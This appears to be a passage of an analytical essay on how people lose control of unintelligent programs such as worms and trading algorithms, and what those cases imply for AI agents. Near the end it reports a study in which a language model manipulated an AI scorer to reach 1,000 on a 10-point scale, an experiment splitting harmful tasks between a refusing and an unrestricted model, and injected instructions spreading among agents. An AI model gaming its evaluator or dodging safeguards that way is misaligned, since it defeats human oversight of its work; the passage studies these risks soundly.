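Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial Evil and the Foundation of Computer Ethics*, classify sources of harm by whether they are natural or artificial and whether they regulate themselves. Of the natural sources, people and animals regulate themselves but floods don't, and of the artificial ones, software viruses do but traffic and pollution don't. They define self-regulation partly as pursuing one's own goals, but a worm doesn't need its own goals to act without anyone choosing its steps.

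The obvious difference between a worm and a landslide is that a worm copies itself. A landslide slows as it uses up its energy, but every machine a worm infects can infect others, which helps explain why worms are hard to stop. Self-copying alone doesn't answer the critic, though, because fire and smallpox also spread this way, and people have long known that both can get out of control.

Delegated authority is a better answer. Knight had authorized SMARS to trade in its name, so the exchanges treated its orders as Knight's own and let most of the trades stand. When NotPetya logged in with an administrator's password, other computers ran its commands as they would have run the administrator's. M.E.Doc's customers had agreed in advance to install whatever updates the firm sent.

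In each case, other machines and institutions handled a valid instruction as they were supposed to. A wall can keep out all water, but a defence against a program with delegated authority has to let thousands of proper orders through and still stop an improper one that looks exactly like them. A limit on the total therefore works better than inspecting each order, since any one of SMARS's 100-share orders would have seemed normal.

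Floridi and Sanders also thought the danger lay in this combination. They thought people might never build truly intelligent programs but could certainly give programs "plenty of autonomy and interactivity". Popular Science adds that people hand over too much because they think the machines are smarter than they are. The roboticist Alan Winfield blames the human habit of attributing intentions to anything that moves. This explanation doesn't fit Knight, where there is no sign that anyone thought the router was clever. Brokers give routers authority over orders because the work is routine and far too fast for people.

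Floridi and Sanders argue that as technology gives people more power over nature, people become responsible for more of what nature does. Most of the ten plagues of Egypt, they say, would now count as negligence. "These things happen" has therefore become a weaker excuse, even for floods. Few people would accept it from the operator of a dam that burst, and it is even harder to accept from a firm that can unplug its own server.

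The critic is still right that harm alone shows nothing interesting about intelligence. But the cases are not trivial, because people built these programs, knew or could have known every line, and still could not stop them in time.

### Misuse and negligence

Premise 3 faces a more serious challenge. NotPetya's creators wanted to do damage, and Knight's managers were careless. Perhaps people misused one program and neglected the other, and control did not fail in either case.

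Suppose that two people have identical copies of a worm as fast as Slammer. One releases it accidentally by connecting the wrong cable during a laboratory test, and the other releases it on purpose. In both cases, the worm reaches half its targets in a little over two minutes, because the epidemic equation doesn't depend on why someone released it. Unlike the attacker, the researcher wants to stop the worm, but this changes the outcome only if the researcher can do something useful in the first two minutes.

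Some of the real cases are hard to sort into accidents and attacks. Kelty reports speculation that Morris released his worm too early or by accident, and WannaCry may have escaped before its developers had finished it. Administrators had to deal with the same traffic whether or not the release was intentional.

Control is an ability, so people can lack it even when they don't want to use it. If NotPetya's attackers had changed their minds an hour after the launch, they could not have restored the data and had no known way to recall the worm. Their malice explains why they launched the attack, but not why it spread to Russian energy companies.

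Intent does matter for prevention. The threat of prison may deter an attacker but won't stop an accident. Careful testing prevents accidents, but an attacker who tests a worm carefully ends up with one that works better. According to Kelty, computer security researchers have concentrated on intent and left ordinary breakdowns to software engineers, so the idea of a normal accident is almost foreign to security research. The Morris worm falls between the two specialities because its author broke in deliberately but overloaded the machines by mistake.

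The charge of negligence is harder to answer, because Knight was negligent. But anyone who makes this charge accepts the argument's conclusion, since people have to build and maintain controls that a machine's lack of intelligence does not provide.

A defender can make a more careful claim, that *competent* people can control any machine that lacks general intelligence. Knight doesn't refute this. But the claim needs a standard of competence that we can check independently. Otherwise every loss of control will count as proof of incompetence, and no evidence could count against the claim. The SEC's market access rule was such a standard for Knight.

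The Morris worm is a problem for the careful claim. Jeff Forys, the administrator at Utah, seems to have been competent, and he still could not keep his machine usable. A defender of the claim can answer that other people were careless, including Morris and the suppliers who had shipped the mail program in its testing mode. The claim then becomes that people can control unintelligent machines if everyone connected to them is competent. That may be true, but it doesn't help an administrator much, because he can vouch only for himself.

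So the objection rules out the idea that unintelligent programs are uncontrollable by nature. Knight and Morris could have tested their programs, and Maersk could have divided its network. But premise 3 is only that they could not control the programs at the time, and that remains true.

### Responsibility without control

The objection also relies on the common assumption that if we can find someone to blame, someone was in control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) treats control as a necessary condition of responsibility. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because you could not have expected or managed an explosion. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost.

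Matthias is mainly concerned with machines that learn. He imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias says such cases leave a *responsibility gap*, because nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. He finds no gap for conventional programs. In his view, the programmer controls every detail of such a program, its errors are always the programmer's, and people can always find and fix those errors.

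This suggests an argument against premise 3. Morris was responsible for his worm, and responsibility requires control, so he must have been in control. But the control that made him responsible was his complete control over the worm's code before he released it. He had almost none over the running copies afterwards. Similarly, we blame a man who drops a brick from a bridge for letting go, even though he can't call it back.

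Matthias himself describes ways of losing control that don't depend on learning. A program that travels through a network acts where its maker cannot observe it, so the maker may hear of a fault too late to intervene. People also cannot supervise a machine that works too fast for them or has information they lack. Matthias is right that people can find and correct the errors in a fixed program, but at Knight they were too late.

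Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders took a different route. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate the question of whether something is a source of good or evil from the question of whether it is responsible. They argue that a program can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality". An agent in their sense has to meet three conditions:

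- *interactivity*, meaning that it responds to a stimulus by changing its state
- *autonomy*, meaning that it can change its state without a stimulus
- *adaptability*, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

A worm interacts with its targets and acts without prompting, but its rules stay fixed, so it seems to fail the adaptability test. Floridi and Sanders add that the answer depends on the *level of abstraction*, the set of features an observer takes into account. Someone who watched only Code Red's traffic might have thought that its rules changed when it switched to attacking the White House website, although anyone who had read the code would have seen one unchanging rule with a date in it. The argument is safer if it doesn't depend on whether a worm is a moral agent. The useful part of their proposal is that we can judge what a program did without first deciding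 whom to blame.

Their earlier paper goes too far in excusing the makers of such programs. It compares an autonomous program to a child, whose parents are not normally responsible for everything it does. It also argues that someone who gives you a coin is hardly responsible for decisions you make by tossing it. By that reasoning, Morris would be less responsible because copies of his worm became immortal at random. But he decided to make the selection random, and he set the odds. A child can also learn to behave differently from how it was raised, while every copy of the worm followed Morris's instructions. A later reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), raises the legitimate question of whether designers could stop being responsible for a program that changes its own programming, but this question doesn't apply to programs that can't do so.

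Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, either nobody deserves blame for a harm or the blame falls indirectly on others, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They see the problem as whether a machine exposes people to an acceptable level of risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the problem a *control gap*, a mismatch between the control someone has and the control they morally ought to have.

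This fits the cases better than Matthias's account. Knight had a wide control gap but no responsibility gap, since the SEC knew whom to fine. In the worm and Knight cases, courts and regulators had people or firms to accuse, though none of the accused had been able to stop the program. The flash crash comes closest to what the law professor Ryan Calo feared in Popular Science, that autonomous systems would produce "a lot of victims without perpetrators".

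Other philosophers include people in the definition of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask what sort of control people need to avoid unreasonable risks and remain responsible for what happens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, recommend designing the technology together with the people and institutions around it, so that the whole fits human reasons and abilities. If control covers the staff, their training and their alarms, then the people at Knight who did not read the 97 e-mails were part of its control system, and their failure was also a failure of control.

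### Famous failures among countless successes

The last objection is to what people tend to infer from the premises, rather than to the premises themselves. Four disasters in three decades is a tiny number compared with all the programs that route orders, run lifts and copy files every day without trouble. Cases chosen because they went badly wrong can't show how often programs go badly wrong.

Choosing cases because they ended in disaster does not weaken the formal argument, since a counterexample counts however it was found. But it makes any estimate of how often such disasters happen unreliable. It also makes their causes hard to identify, because old code and missing limits may be just as common in firms that never had a disaster.

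To say how often people lose control of unintelligent systems, we would need a base rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{number of times people lost control}}{\text{number of systems} \times \text{years in operation}}$$

Nobody seems to have published such a figure. The count of failures is incomplete because people have little reason to report a loss of control that did little harm. We know about the Xerox worm because Shoch and Hupp chose to describe it. Regulators mentioned Knight's loss in 2011 and Citigroup's smaller accident in 2018 in their findings about much bigger failures that came later. A typical loss of control is therefore less harmful than the famous cases suggest, but it may also be more common.

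A long record of success is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose $n$ systems each run for a year and nobody loses control of any of them. If each system independently has a yearly probability $p$ of loss of control, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the record rules out only rates above $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million years of operation, combined across all systems, without a failure.

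Programs often don't fail independently, either, so a million copies of one program may amount to a single trial. If each of Maersk's 150 or so domain controllers had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing in a given week, independently of the others, the chance of losing all but one in the same week would be less than one in $10^{290}$. NotPetya took out all but one in about an hour because they shared the same weakness.

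Even an accurate rate could mislead. Knight disabled Power Peg's counter in 2005, and the fault did nothing for about seven years, or some 1,750 trading days. On those figures, the router had a success rate of more than 99.9 per cent. Spread over the whole period, the $460 million loss comes to about $260,000 a day, or roughly 6 per cent of Knight's daily revenue in 2012. Knight could have survived that, but it had to pay the whole sum at once. Matthias similarly argues, in discussing responsibility, that knowing 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly is no guarantee against an error in any of them.

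The answer also depends on which systems one counts. Loss of control is surely very rare among all unintelligent machines, thermostats included. It is close to certain for self-copying programs released onto other people's computers when their authors kept no way to recall them. A trading program with access to the market and no working limit on its positions falls somewhere in between. A firm will learn more about its own risk by asking which of these its program resembles than from an average over all of them.

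## How much damage a program that cannot adapt could do

Even when people lose control of a program, the damage is usually limited. Administrators cleared most of the Morris worm within days. Knight's program stopped after 45 minutes, and the several billion dollars that NotPetya cost were a small part of the world economy. Someone who thinks unintelligent machines are safe can therefore admit that people lost control in these cases, but argue that the harm was limited because a program that cannot change runs into obstacles that an intelligent opponent would try to get around.

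This reply is a good objection to the stronger claim that such programs could cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't restore the claim that people can control them.

### Five limits on a worm

A worm can infect only machines that have the flaw it exploits. WannaCry worked against Windows 8 and earlier versions, which ran on about 400 million computers in 2017, or roughly a fifth of the world's total according to Halstead and Righetti. Microsoft knew of no infected Windows 10 users. A human intruder could have looked for another flaw in Windows 10, but WannaCry was written to exploit only one.

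Patching lowers the number of vulnerable machines further, but slowly. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. People are probably faster now. In 2021, when attackers were breaking into Microsoft's Exchange mail servers, owners had patched 80 per cent of them within 10 days of the fix. That is still far too slow once a fast worm is spreading, so patching mainly protects people who install the patch before the attack. WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared a month or two after the patch. If a worm used a flaw the software's maker didn't know about, no machine would have a patch on the first day.

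A worm's copies can also slow one another down by congesting the network. Slammer's did, but the worm still reached nearly all its targets, and the congestion was the damage it caused. A worm's author can avoid this slowdown by making the worm send less traffic.

A destructive worm also disables the machines it spreads from. Suppose that each copy infects $K$ new machines per hour early in the outbreak and runs for $L$ hours before its payload puts the machine out of action. It then infects about $KL$ others, and the outbreak grows only if

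$$KL > 1$$

WannaCry's infections doubled about every 1.2 hours, which gives a $K$ of 0.58 per hour. At that rate, a worm that disabled each machine within about 1.7 hours of infecting it would die out. WannaCry could keep spreading because it encrypted mainly data files, whereas NotPetya made the whole disk unusable. An author can program the payload to wait until the worm has spread widely. Halstead and Righetti point out that this makes the worm harder to write. The delay also gives defenders time to find it.

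Finally, a fixed program cannot adapt to a defence that its author did not foresee. Creating a folder with the right name kept the Morris worm from installing itself, and registering one web address halted most of WannaCry. An author can ease the other four limits before release by choosing a common flaw, keeping it secret, sending fewer packets and delaying the payload. But nobody can prepare a worm for every future defence, so the author can only get round this limit by changing the worm after release.

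### Conficker and its author

The Conficker worm appeared on 21 November 2008 and exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later.

Every day, each copy of the Conficker worm generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The worm's author could generate the same list and had to register only one address on it to reach the copies. Researchers soon learned to generate the list too, and a coalition of companies, academics and internet registries began registering or blocking the addresses first. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the contest that followed. Nobody had identified the author, who may have been several people.

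| What defenders did | How the author changed the worm |
|---|---|
| Cut off access to a file on an outside website that the first version relied on | Version B, in December 2008, carried the file itself |
| Blocked the 250 daily addresses | Version B++, in February 2009, could receive updates without contacting a particular address |
| Extended the blocking | Version C, a few weeks later, generated 50,000 addresses a day and let infected machines update one another |
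| Offered security updates and removal tools | Successive versions disabled antivirus programs and blocked security websites |

A person followed what the defenders were doing and wrote new code, so the adaptation came from outside the worm.

These updates explain only part of Conficker's persistence. The coalition kept most copies cut off from the author, so most infected machines never received version C. A year after the first release, versions A and B were still on between 5 and 13 million computers, and the number had levelled off. Version C had the most elaborate countermeasures against the defenders but lasted less well, declining from over a million internet addresses in April 2009 to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. The comparison isn't quite fair, because version C mostly reached machines that already had an earlier version, while A and B could still infect new ones.

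Conficker's author had stopped updating the worm years before *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) examined the machines it still infected. The study used logs from addresses that defenders had taken over, which infected machines kept contacting for instructions. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by about 37 per cent a year, halving about every 18 months. Cleaning up Conficker seemed to take even longer than replacing computers that ran Windows XP. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their machines, but the study found that these had no visible effect. Differences between countries had more to do with their level of technical development and their use of unlicensed software.

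Version B was the only update that clearly mattered. It could spread through USB sticks and weak passwords, so it reached machines that the first version could not. It also switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove. It is hard to say how many later infections depended on these additions. But the author had finished them within six weeks of the first release, and the worm then survived for years without further help because the machines' owners didn't remove it.

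Conficker did little harm for its size. In April 2009 its author used version C to install a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100, and close to a million people bought it. Otherwise, millions of infected machines did nothing because defenders had blocked their instructions. It was fortunate that Conficker depended on instructions, because a worm that already carries a destructive payload can do damage without them.

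### Estimates of the worst case

Much of the early work on worst cases was about speed. In 2002 Staniford and colleagues described how an attacker could skip the slow start of a worm like Code Red by listing likely targets in advance. Each copy would pass half of its remaining list to the next machine it infected. On the Code Red figures, this would remove about five of the eight hours the worm needed to reach 90 per cent of vulnerable machines. If copies also coordinated their searches, they might infect nearly all of those machines in a few minutes to an hour. With a list covering the whole internet, they would need tens of seconds.

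Two years later, Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated an even faster worm in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*. It was a version of Slammer whose author had listed every vulnerable machine in advance and planned the order of infection. It reached 95 per cent of a million machines in 510 milliseconds. No person could respond in that time, but the extra speed would not make any more machines vulnerable, so the worm could still infect only those on its list.

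*Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson's estimate of the damage the worst plausible worm could do. They assumed an attack on the United States through commonly used Windows services. Bekker called the calculation crude. It was meant to help decide how much society should spend on defence.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done damage of about $100 billion in 2017. They reach this figure by comparing four rough calculations:

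| Scenario | Main assumption | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry without its kill switch, and with no machine patched | Infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours, and each costs the same | $6 billion after two more hours; $3.9 trillion after 13 |
| NotPetya released worldwide | Every country loses 0.5 per cent of GDP, as Ukraine's finance minister said his had | $408 billion |
| NotPetya released worldwide | It destroys 5 per cent of 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $25 billion |
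| Scenarios by the insurer Lloyd's (2019) | A worm sent by e-mail encrypts about 30 to 73 million computers | $85 billion to $193 billion |

The third result contains an arithmetic error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not $25 billion. The corrected figure is still a low estimate because it leaves out lost business.

The trillions in the first calculation depend on growth that could not continue. After 13 hours the projection reaches 444 million infections, more than the 400 million machines that WannaCry could infect. Under the full epidemic equation, the worm would have infected about half of those machines by then. People would also have had most of a day to disconnect and patch their computers.

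Halstead and Righetti recognise both problems and add that damage may not grow in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less to the damage. They think this makes damage above $100 billion less plausible, but they call that judgement subjective.

The Lloyd's scenarios therefore strongly influence the final figure. The longest WannaCry projection is about 20 times the highest Lloyd's total, because it assumes six times as many infected computers and over three times the cost per computer. Lloyd's assumed that a worm would infect about 15 per cent of the computers in a typical affected company, but its imaginary worm needed someone to open an e-mail, unlike WannaCry. In the real attacks, some organisations lost 90 per cent of their machines. Lloyd's also didn't fully explain how it calculated lost revenue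 or the effects on other companies.

The $100 billion figure depends on which rough calculation one trusts, and the true worst case could have been several times higher or lower. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound, because security software has improved and can now recognise both known code and suspicious behaviour. That bound isn't firm, since two of the three Lloyd's scenarios exceed it.

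### Whether $100 billion is a catastrophe

Definitions of catastrophe differ widely. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than $1 billion in property damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, in a single incident. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that $10 billion in damage would not count as a global catastrophe but that $10 trillion, or 10 million deaths, would.

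A worm that did $100 billion of damage would exceed the Californian amount of $1 billion a hundredfold, but it would do only a hundredth of the $10 trillion of damage that Bostrom and Ćirković thought clearly sufficient. The loss would be about an eighth of one per cent of the world's annual output. Nothing in the estimates suggests that a worm that cannot adapt would do harm on the scale of a whole society, which is the meaning of catastrophe that matters for this argument. However, the estimates cover only economic damage, which is a poor measure of the harm done when hospitals lose their computers.

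Totals like these are also hard to compare with market losses, because buyers can reverse much of a fall in prices. A share price is what the next buyer will pay. When the E-mini fell on 6 May 2010, the companies in the index still had their factories and customers, so buyers had good reason to return. Most investors who had not sold recovered the value of their shares within minutes.

If an investor sells a share worth $40 for $1 at the bottom of a crash, the investor loses $39 and the buyer gains $39. The exchange has a record of both sides and can cancel the trade, but it doesn't always do so, as Knight Capital found. A firm can also go bankrupt before prices recover.

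When NotPetya erased a file, nobody gained what the owner lost, and no authority could restore it by a ruling. The owner could recover it only from another copy. Maersk recovered its user records because one server in Ghana had been offline, but a backup can't return the days of work a company loses while it rebuilds. In the Lloyd's scenario closest to WannaCry, lost productivity and consumption account for $50 billion of the $59 billion in direct losses, while cleaning the machines accounts for only $8 billion.

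### Viruses that vary

Biological viruses have no intelligence, yet they have caused catastrophes. Covid-19 has killed more than 7 million people by official counts. Like a worm, a virus spreads when its host copies it, but its copies vary.

Copying errors produce variants, most of which spread no better or do worse. Occasionally one spreads faster, perhaps because it can infect people who are immune to the others. If two variants grow at daily rates $K_1$ and $K_2$, the ratio between their numbers of infections changes as

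$$\frac{n_2(t)}{n_1(t)} = \frac{n_2(0)}{n_1(0)}\,e^{(K_2-K_1)t}$$

Suppose one infection in a million is of a new variant whose daily growth rate is 0.1 higher than the old variant's. The new variant becomes as common as the old one after about 138 days. The viral population has then changed in a way that helps it evade people's immunity, even though no individual virus has responded to anything.

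Computer worms rarely evolve because computers copy programs almost perfectly, and a random error usually breaks the program. Shoch and Hupp suspected such an error when their Xerox worm went wrong. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* imagines people giving useful programs the ability to hide, copy themselves and modify their own code, after which the programs evolve until they choke the internet. This scenario is speculative and requires abilities that Slammer and NotPetya did not have.

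Adaptation doesn't require intelligence. By Chollet's standard, a virus population learns very inefficiently, since it may go through billions of failed copies to arrive at one useful change. It can adapt this way because each copy takes very few resources to make. A worm whose code never changes cannot get round an obstacle its makers didn't foresee, but this is because nothing varies its code and no author updates it, not because it lacks intelligence.

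Adaptation isn't necessary for a catastrophe either. The smallpox virus changes slowly, and the vaccine against it kept working until the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Yet smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century, even though Edward Jenner had first tested a vaccine in 1796. As with Conficker, an effective defence existed but did not protect those who hadn't received it. Worms have done far less harm than smallpox, mainly because people can restore an infected computer by reinstalling its software.

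## Whether the cases carry over to AI agents

When the Morris worm failed to get into the University of Pennsylvania's computers, it repeated the same attacks for 12 hours. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools, can try another method when one fails. People defending against an agent therefore can't rely on it to keep repeating failed attacks, a weakness that helped to end the older outbreaks. But a capable agent also needs far more computing power than the 376-byte Slammer worm, and it often runs on machines that a company can switch off. Judging AI agents by the older cases may therefore lead people to underestimate the danger in some respects and overestimate it in others.

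### How writers on AI use the cases

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, drew three lessons from the flash crash. First, simple programs can interact in unexpected ways, and the risk may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Second, sensible people had given the selling program an instruction that assumed heavy trading meant plentiful buyers, and the program kept following it after the assumption failed because "the algorithm just does what it does". Third, he credited the exchange's automatic pause with helping to end the crash, and argued that people need to install such safeguards in advance because they would react too slowly themselves.

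Bostrom called the crash a digression. He wrote that the programs "were not particularly intelligent or sophisticated" and that the threat they posed was "fundamentally different" from that of superintelligence. So he did not offer the crash as evidence that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous. His point about assumptions also applies less directly to today's agents than to the 2010 program. An AI agent with the same order to sell might notice that the buyers had gone, as a good human trader would. Noticing would help only if the agent then stopped or asked someone, which it might not do.

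Other writers make the simpler point that harm does not require intelligence. An article quoted in OODA Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Isn't a Threat Yet* (2015) warned that a machine "doesn’t have to be superintelligent to do a lot of damage", citing flash crashes, which it blamed on minor bugs. A minor bug did cause Knight's loss, but in the 2010 crash most of the programs did roughly what their owners wanted. An article from Harvard Law School opens with the 1988 worm, which spread out of control without any intelligence, but the law professor Lawrence Lessig describes loss of control in it as a "runaway threat" that arises as technologies become superintelligent.

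Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) asks whether armed forces could accidentally start a "flash war", a worry he repeated in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, compares this risk to trading because rival trading programs compete at speeds people can't match. He quotes the researcher Heather Roff, who imagined two hostile countries whose machines patrol the same border with permission to act in self-defence. If each side's machines are linked to others, one response could set off the next before any commander understood the first.

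No authority can pause both sides of a war the way an exchange can pause trading for everyone. Bradford Tousley, a director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that "there’s no ‘time out’ in the military". Tousley still wasn't worried about a flash war, because weapons have to travel. He said even a hypersonic missile takes 20 minutes to cover 700 miles. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where events take milliseconds. But 20 minutes may not be enough, since Knight's staff needed more than twice as long to stop a program running on the firm's own computers.

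Scharre makes Knight's failure look simpler than it was. He writes that the firm went bankrupt and that there was "no way to stop it" because the developers had not installed a kill switch. Investors rescued Knight, and its staff could have disconnected it from the exchanges but had no guidance on when to do so. An army that learned only about the missing switch might install one and still not know when to use it.

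### Programs that respond to one another

Scharre also describes a price war on Amazon in 2011, as do Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*. Once a day, one bookseller's program set the price of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, at 0.9983 times a rival's price. A few hours later the rival's program set its own price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. If $p_t$ is the rival's price on day $t$, then

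$$p_{t+1} = 1.270589 \times 0.9983 \times p_t \approx 1.268\,p_t$$

The price rises as long as the product of the two multipliers is above one. At this rate, a price of $100 would pass $23 million in 52 days. The actual price reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone noticed. Each rule made sense on its own. The first seller was undercutting the competition, and the rival probably planned to buy the first seller's copy if anyone placed an order. Neither program was fast, but the loop continued, as in Wiener's bottle factory, because nobody who could stop it knew about it.

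Chiodo and Müller call such events algorithmic collisions, and count the flash crash and Knight's loss among them. Knight is a doubtful example, because the fault lay in one firm's own systems. Chiodo and Müller argue that the problem grows quickly with the number of systems, because $n$ systems form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Halving the number of systems from 1,000 to 500 reduces the number of pairs by about three quarters, from 499,500 to 124,750. They therefore propose registers and licences, partly to reduce the number of collisions. But the number of pairs is a poor measure of danger in a market, where programs affect one another through a shared price. Removing half the high-frequency traders on 6 May 2010 might have left even fewer buyers.

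Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat the flash crash as an early case of autonomous agents in a feedback loop. They think it was distinctive for its speed, which competition forces on trading firms and could force on the users of AI agents. They also warn that a few AI models may end up making the decisions for a vast number of seemingly independent agents, which might then all buy or sell at once.

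Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt to one another to be less predictable than fixed programs. Their support is mainly mathematical. Under modest conditions, a common learning rule called Q-learning leads a single learner to the best strategy, but several learners using it can keep reacting to one another in a cycle and never settle. In models with many learners, chaotic behaviour can become the norm. Hammond and colleagues knew of no such chaos among the most advanced AI systems. The flash crash doesn't provide the missing evidence, because the high-frequency traders hardly changed their behaviour while prices fell.

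*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) adapts the same case study and predicts that AI agents would have "even more flexible means" of exploiting a troubled market, and might destabilise one on purpose. The prediction is plausible, but the events of 2010 are not evidence for it.

An experiment by Jones and others, described by Hammond and colleagues, suggests that testing AI models one at a time can miss a danger, as testing each trading program alone would have done in 2010. Jones and others combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker model that has few restrictions. They divided harmful tasks into parts and gave each part to the model that would do it. Each model alone succeeded in producing insecure code less than 3 per cent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. The models are now old, and a person designed the division of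 labour, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would combine this way by themselves.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied trading programs that do learn. In a simulated market, several programs learned by trial and error which orders were most profitable. They could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate, but they settled on the kind of restrained trading that earns a cartel its extra profit. In some conditions they had learned strategies that punished a rival for trading too aggressively. In others, a shared flaw in how they learned made them give up on aggressive strategies after unlucky results, so they did not discover that those strategies would have been profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity". The programs were much simpler learners than language models, but the simulation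 shows that learning can lead programs to a bad result even when they are not clever.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a calmer forecast, in which control stays mainly with people and organisations, and people spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome. The Citigroup case gives the forecast some support, because ordinary engineering limits stopped or suspended most of a $444 billion mistake. But an organisation was also in charge at Knight Capital, and its program still ran for 45 minutes. The forecast therefore depends on whether organisations that use AI agents build such limits before they need them.

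### Copying, speed, adaptation, aims and stopping

| | Worms and trading programs | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Slammer's 376 bytes could copy themselves onto any machine with the right flaw | An operator can start thousands of copies, but a capable model needs powerful computers |
| Speed | Up to thousands of infection attempts or trades a second | Often seconds or longer for each step, though many agents can work at once |
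| Adaptation | None in the main cases, unless a person releases an update | An agent can change its method when one fails |
| Aims | Fixed rules | A goal in ordinary words, with many of the steps left to the agent |
| Stopping | Hard to recall from other people's machines, but often easy to block once understood | A company can shut off a model on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded |

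An agent is easier to contain than a worm because it is larger and slower. The most capable models can't spread from one office computer to the next as the Morris worm did. But agents act on the text they read, including messages from other agents, so a harmful instruction can spread among them even if the model itself does not. Hammond and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that such attacks work against networks of language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes an experiment in which false information planted in one agent persisted and spread through group chats. The epidemic model applies here too, since the text spreads if each affected agent passes it on to more than one other.

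AI agents can adapt in ways the older programs could not, so the older cases understate the risk. In 2018 Scharre could still write that malicious software, "at least today, is static". He thought Conficker's weakness was that its updates came only as fast as people could write them. He asked Mike Walker about a worm that could rewrite itself. Walker had run a DARPA contest in which programs exploited flaws in their rivals' software while repairing flaws in their own. He replied that such a worm would need to write new code towards a goal, and compared predicting that ability to predicting time travel, saying "We don’t have a path."

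Halstead and Righetti report that AI systems can now discover and exploit flaws in real software. Walker and David Brumley, whose team won the contest, both expected automatic tools to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can check their own code before releasing it. But Brumley also thought a self-adapting worm might get out of control and be "a really big pain for a while".

An AI agent adapts in a different way from a program that rewrites itself. Training usually fixes the numbers that determine how a model responds, and they don't change while the agent works. In that narrow sense an agent is as fixed as Code Red, and Hammond and colleagues' definition would count it as non-adaptive. But the difference that matters to a defender is that the agent's fixed rules cover almost any situation that someone can describe in words, so it can respond to obstacles its makers did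 not foresee.

Because an agent works towards a goal, it may also treat a safeguard as an obstacle. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how hidden commands can manipulate such models. They asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4 per cent of cases and got a score of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when told that a person would score them. The documents had supplied the trick, so the test is weak evidence of how often agents would think of it themselves.

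Knight's router could not have used persuasion to get past a limit on its positions. Nor could an AI agent persuade its way past a limit that simply counts shares or money, though it might look for a route that the limit doesn't cover. An overseer that is itself a language model is easier to influence than such a limit.

Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses when interacting agents behave abnormally, as the exchange paused trading in 2010. This would be practical where all the agents have to act through one exchange or one company's servers. Agents that act across the open internet, like the worms, have no common point where they could all be paused.

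### AI help for people who write worms

AI could also increase the danger from worms without making the worms more intelligent. Most would-be attackers lack an exploit good enough to spread a worm widely, and an AI model could help them write one. The resulting worm's behavior might be as fixed as Slammer's, in which case the older outbreaks would be direct precedents rather than analogies.

To estimate how much this would matter, Halstead and Righetti questioned 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters in each wave of a survey between July 2025 and January 2026. Respondents considered two scenarios. In one, AI did not improve any further. In the other, a study at the end of 2025 had found that the best AI models enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop such an exploit within three months of full-time work. Unless told otherwise, respondents were to assume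 that anyone could download the models and that the models had no safeguards.

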